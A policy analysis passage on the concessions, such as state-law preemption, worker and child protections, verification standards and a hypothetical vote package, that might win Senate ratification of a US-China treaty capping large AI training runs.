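Many AI companies would like Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws. They dislike following different rules in different states and might tolerate a treaty more easily if it came with a single national standard.

The ten-year moratorium that the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025 was a generous version of this idea. It offered states a share of $500 million for AI projects if they complied. Shortly before the vote, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Ted Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws protecting children and artists. She then abandoned the deal, so even a shorter moratorium with exceptions did not keep the votes it needed.

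Republicans tried again that November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress left preemption out of that year's defense bill. In June 2026 two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a bill that would trade a three-year freeze on state laws on AI development for twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*). The bill would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

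House Democrats rejected the bill within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Senate Democrats also suspect that companies have too much influence over federal policy. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked the administration in October about industry's role in its unpublished AI framework.

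A deal may be easier in the new Congress because each side can block the other. Democrats will control both houses, but any law they pass must survive Trump's veto, as Londono (2026) pointed out for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election could lead to a federal AI standard. The law needed to carry out a treaty would be a natural place for that standard.

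Preempting state AI laws would cost the Treasury little but could leave the public with less protection. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. If Congress overrode those laws and the treaty later collapsed, the United States might have fewer restraints on developers than before. Congress could avoid this by overriding only state rules that cover the same training runs as the treaty, and only while the treaty is in force.

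Companies might also ask for compensation. The 1998 law on chemical inspections lets a company sue over lost trade secrets, but it does not pay for products the company might have sold. Compensation for an AI cap would mean guessing the profits from models that nobody had built, and companies could spend the money preparing for the cap to end.

### Protections for workers and children

No arms treaty came with broad protections for workers or children. The closest example is a condition on safer ways to destroy chemical weapons, which Senator Wendell Ford of Kentucky won in 1997. Trade policy is a better precedent, because since 1962 Congress has offered aid to workers who lose their jobs to imports, often to make trade agreements easier to accept.

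In October 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to keep minors from using AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or partners. The next month Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed requiring companies to report layoffs caused by AI. Reporting layoffs would be cheap, but aid for displaced workers could cost billions of dollars a year if AI eliminated many jobs.

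These protections would barely affect the race between the United States and China, but they could keep Democrats in the coalition and give a Republican like Hawley something to show voters. Child safety protections would be the easiest to combine with preemption of state laws. When Trump ordered his officials in December 2025 to draft a national standard that would override state laws, he told them to leave child safety laws alone.

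Some demands could be unrelated to AI. Senators arguing over the September summit also raised trade, religious freedom and Beijing's repression of critics abroad, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). A separate resolution or sanctions bill might satisfy these senators, whereas making the treaty conditional on China's treatment of dissidents would almost certainly kill it.

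### Conditions on withdrawal, reporting and proof

Senators could write these demands into the resolution of ratification. In 1997 the Senate required the president to seek its support for staying in the Chemical Weapons Convention if another member's serious violation lasted more than a year. For AI, senators would probably want a shorter period, because a developer could train a much stronger model in less than a year.

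Senators already use this kind of leverage in the defense bill. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) found that the Senate version includes many reporting requirements and limits officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Such conditions are small concessions, and they could help a treaty by making the administration keep monitoring China.

The standard of proof senators set for compliance could decide whether the treaty survived. No president could honestly certify that China had no secret AI project, so a condition requiring this would block the treaty while looking like an ordinary verification requirement. In the 1988 debate over the INF Treaty, Paul Nitze defended a more practical standard, that the United States must be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. An AI treaty could use the same standard if intelligence agencies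 could say how large a secret training run would have to be to matter and how long they would need to find it.

Hawks might also ask for automatic withdrawal if China cheated. Lamberth and Scharre note that Britain, France and the Soviet Union attached a similar condition to the 1925 ban on poison gas, declaring that it would no longer bind them if another country broke it. They also cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. An automatic rule might therefore add little to what would happen anyway, and a false alarm could end the treaty. It would be safer to require quick consultations and then let the president decide, though hawks might find that too weak.

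### A hypothetical package

Suppose Trump sends the Senate a treaty in 2027 that caps the largest training runs in both countries for three years, and 50 of the 56 Democrats and 8 of the 44 Republicans support it from the start. That makes 58 votes, nine short of two-thirds. All the vote numbers are invented.

| Item | Wins | Loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More money for intelligence and inspections | 3 Republicans who doubt verification | None | 61 |
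| Exemption for military uses, but not for training above the cap | 3 Republicans close to the armed forces | 1 Democrat opposed to autonomous weapons | 63 |
| Staff and legal authority to restart training | 2 Republicans who expect China to cheat | None | 65 |
| Chip ban stays, but equipment rules ease if China passes inspections | 2 Republican China hawks | None | 67 |
| Preemption of state rules on the same training runs | 2 Republicans close to industry | 3 Democrats | 66 |
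| Child safety rules and reports on AI layoffs | 2 of those 3 Democrats | None | 68 |
| Yearly certification and a short notice period for withdrawal | 1 Republican | None | 69 |

The package passes with two votes to spare. A tougher chip item, with permanent bans on both chips and equipment, might have won four Republicans and two Democrats instead of two Republicans. But China would probably have refused to ratify the treaty, making those votes useless. Negotiators would need to learn what China would accept before offering hawks anything on chips.

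Preemption is a poor trade in this example because it gains two Republicans but loses three Democrats, and Trump then has to add protections for workers and children to win two of the Democrats back. If he dropped both preemption and the protections, he would still have 68 votes. He might keep them anyway, because he wants preemption for its own sake and because companies that got a national standard would have less reason to resist inspections.

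The items would also take effect at different times. Congress could write the preemption law to begin only when the treaty did, so senators who wanted the law would have to help the treaty pass. Trump could not make defense money conditional on the treaty without threatening to withhold something he says the country needs, as Carter found with SALT II. Opponents could take the money for intelligence and military AI and then vote against the treaty.

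### Whether the price would defeat the purpose

Some of these concessions could speed up the race the treaty is supposed to slow. In his letter, Kennedy promised vigorous underground testing in return for a ban on testing elsewhere, and the $85 billion plan that accompanied New START paid for laboratories and plants that are still operating now that the treaty has expired. Money for AI could do more harm than money for warheads, because researchers and methods move easily between military and commercial projects. A Chinese general could also cite the American package to request equal funding.

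Supporters of a treaty could reply that defense, readiness and verification need not make the most advanced models more capable. This argument is most convincing for verification, because inspectors, chip counts and satellite photographs do not help anyone train a better model. A government that trusts its monitoring also has less reason to race out of fear. Much defensive work does not make models more capable either. Hospitals and power companies can fix known software flaws and keep backups without a more powerful AI system.

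The reply is weaker on military models and on the staff kept ready to restart training. A military exemption that covered training above the cap would fund what the treaty forbade. A readiness program might gradually do the same if its researchers improved training methods. Congress could reduce the risk by applying the cap to government laboratories and assigning the reserve staff to safety testing and inspections. The staff would then lose some of their skill at building new models, and hawks would argue, with some justification, that the country was less ready.

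What the payments fund matters more than their size. Private companies already pay for nearly all the training of advanced models in the United States, so a few billion dollars for monitoring would add little to the AI race, while a binding cap on those companies could slow it considerably. A small military program with no limit on its training runs could do much more damage than a large inspection budget.

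Readiness programs might also outlast the treaty's limits, as the MX missile outlasted SALT II. A computing reserve built for a three-year cap would probably still exist when the cap ended, with a staff and a budget to protect. Senators deciding whether to renew the treaty might then consult the reserve's directors, among other experts.
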